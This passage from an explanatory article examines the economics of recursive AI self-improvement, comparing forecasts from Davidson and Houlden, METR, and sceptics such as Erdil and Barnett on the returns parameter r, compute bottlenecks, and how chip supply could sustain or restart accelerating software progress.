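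The model has three main inputs: r, the distance to the limits, and how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research. This initial speed-up can matter more than r. If full automation at first makes progress ten times as fast, every time in the earlier table shrinks to a tenth. Ten doublings then take under five months with an r of 1.2, and about two years with an r of 0.7. With an r of 0.7, the pace would fall throughout, from ten times the old rate to little more than the old rate, but software would still become 1,024 times as efficient. Software progress could therefore come in a large and disruptive burst even with an r below one, although an explosion in the strict sense needs an r above one. The model holds experiment compute fixed, so the size of the initial jump depends on how much additional labour can speed up research without additional compute.

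METR's work is more cautious because it starts from what AI does now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, led by METR's Tom Cunningham, puts the current feedback at about 60 per cent of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. In a later note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill consider reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out. They write that the evidence for none of these is overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. This is compatible with Davidson and Houlden's forecast, which begins only once AI has fully automated the research, because feedback that is too weak today could become strong enough when people no longer have to do part of the work.

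The best-known sceptics include Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who founded the startup Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites all three for the view that a lack of high-quality data could hold back AI's capabilities. On this view, researchers inside a data centre, however numerous, would mostly improve scores on the tests they already have, and AI would learn other kinds of work only by practising them. Erdil's chess estimate of 0.83 also implies that the loop would fade. Epoch AI, where Erdil and Barnett used to work, has raised the compute objection too. In a post that Davidson quotes, it argues that if insight and experiments are complements, a software-driven acceleration lasts only until compute becomes the bottleneck. It also concedes that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other.

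The two sides therefore disagree less about today's AI than about quantities that nobody has measured well. Sceptics have a strong case against indefinite acceleration, since most estimates of r fall below one once compute is counted as a necessary input. Their case against a burst of acceleration lasting a year or two is weaker, because even an elasticity of 0.83 would allow a 30-fold speed-up. In August 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the probability at 20 per cent, and the forecasters put it at 8 per cent.

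### How chips could restart the loop

More chips would help even if software could not sustain acceleration by itself. If r is 1.2 and compute gets two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assume, the gain with a fixed stock of chips is 1.2 × 1/3 = 0.4. This is below 1, so growth fades.

If the company doubles its chips, it can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then doubles, which produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency. The feedback adds another 0.48 of a doubling, then 0.19 and so on, for a total of 1.2/(1 − 0.4) = 2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. If a company's chips grew at that rate, its software efficiency would double every three and a half months for as long as the chip supply kept up.

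That would be fast but steady growth. It would accelerate only if better AI also increased the supply of chips. In this example, each doubling of efficiency would have to bring more than half a doubling of chips, because 1.2 × (1/3 + 1/2) = 1. Better AI could do this by designing chips, running factories or earning the money to buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the last of these effects as self-evident for a single company, though it notes that AI companies still depend largely on investors. It also mentions non-technical obstacles, such as the local opposition that led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

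A company whose software progress had stalled could get more research compute immediately by serving fewer customers, and within months by outbidding its rivals for chips. Neither step would add to the world's supply of chips, which can grow only as fast as factories produce them.
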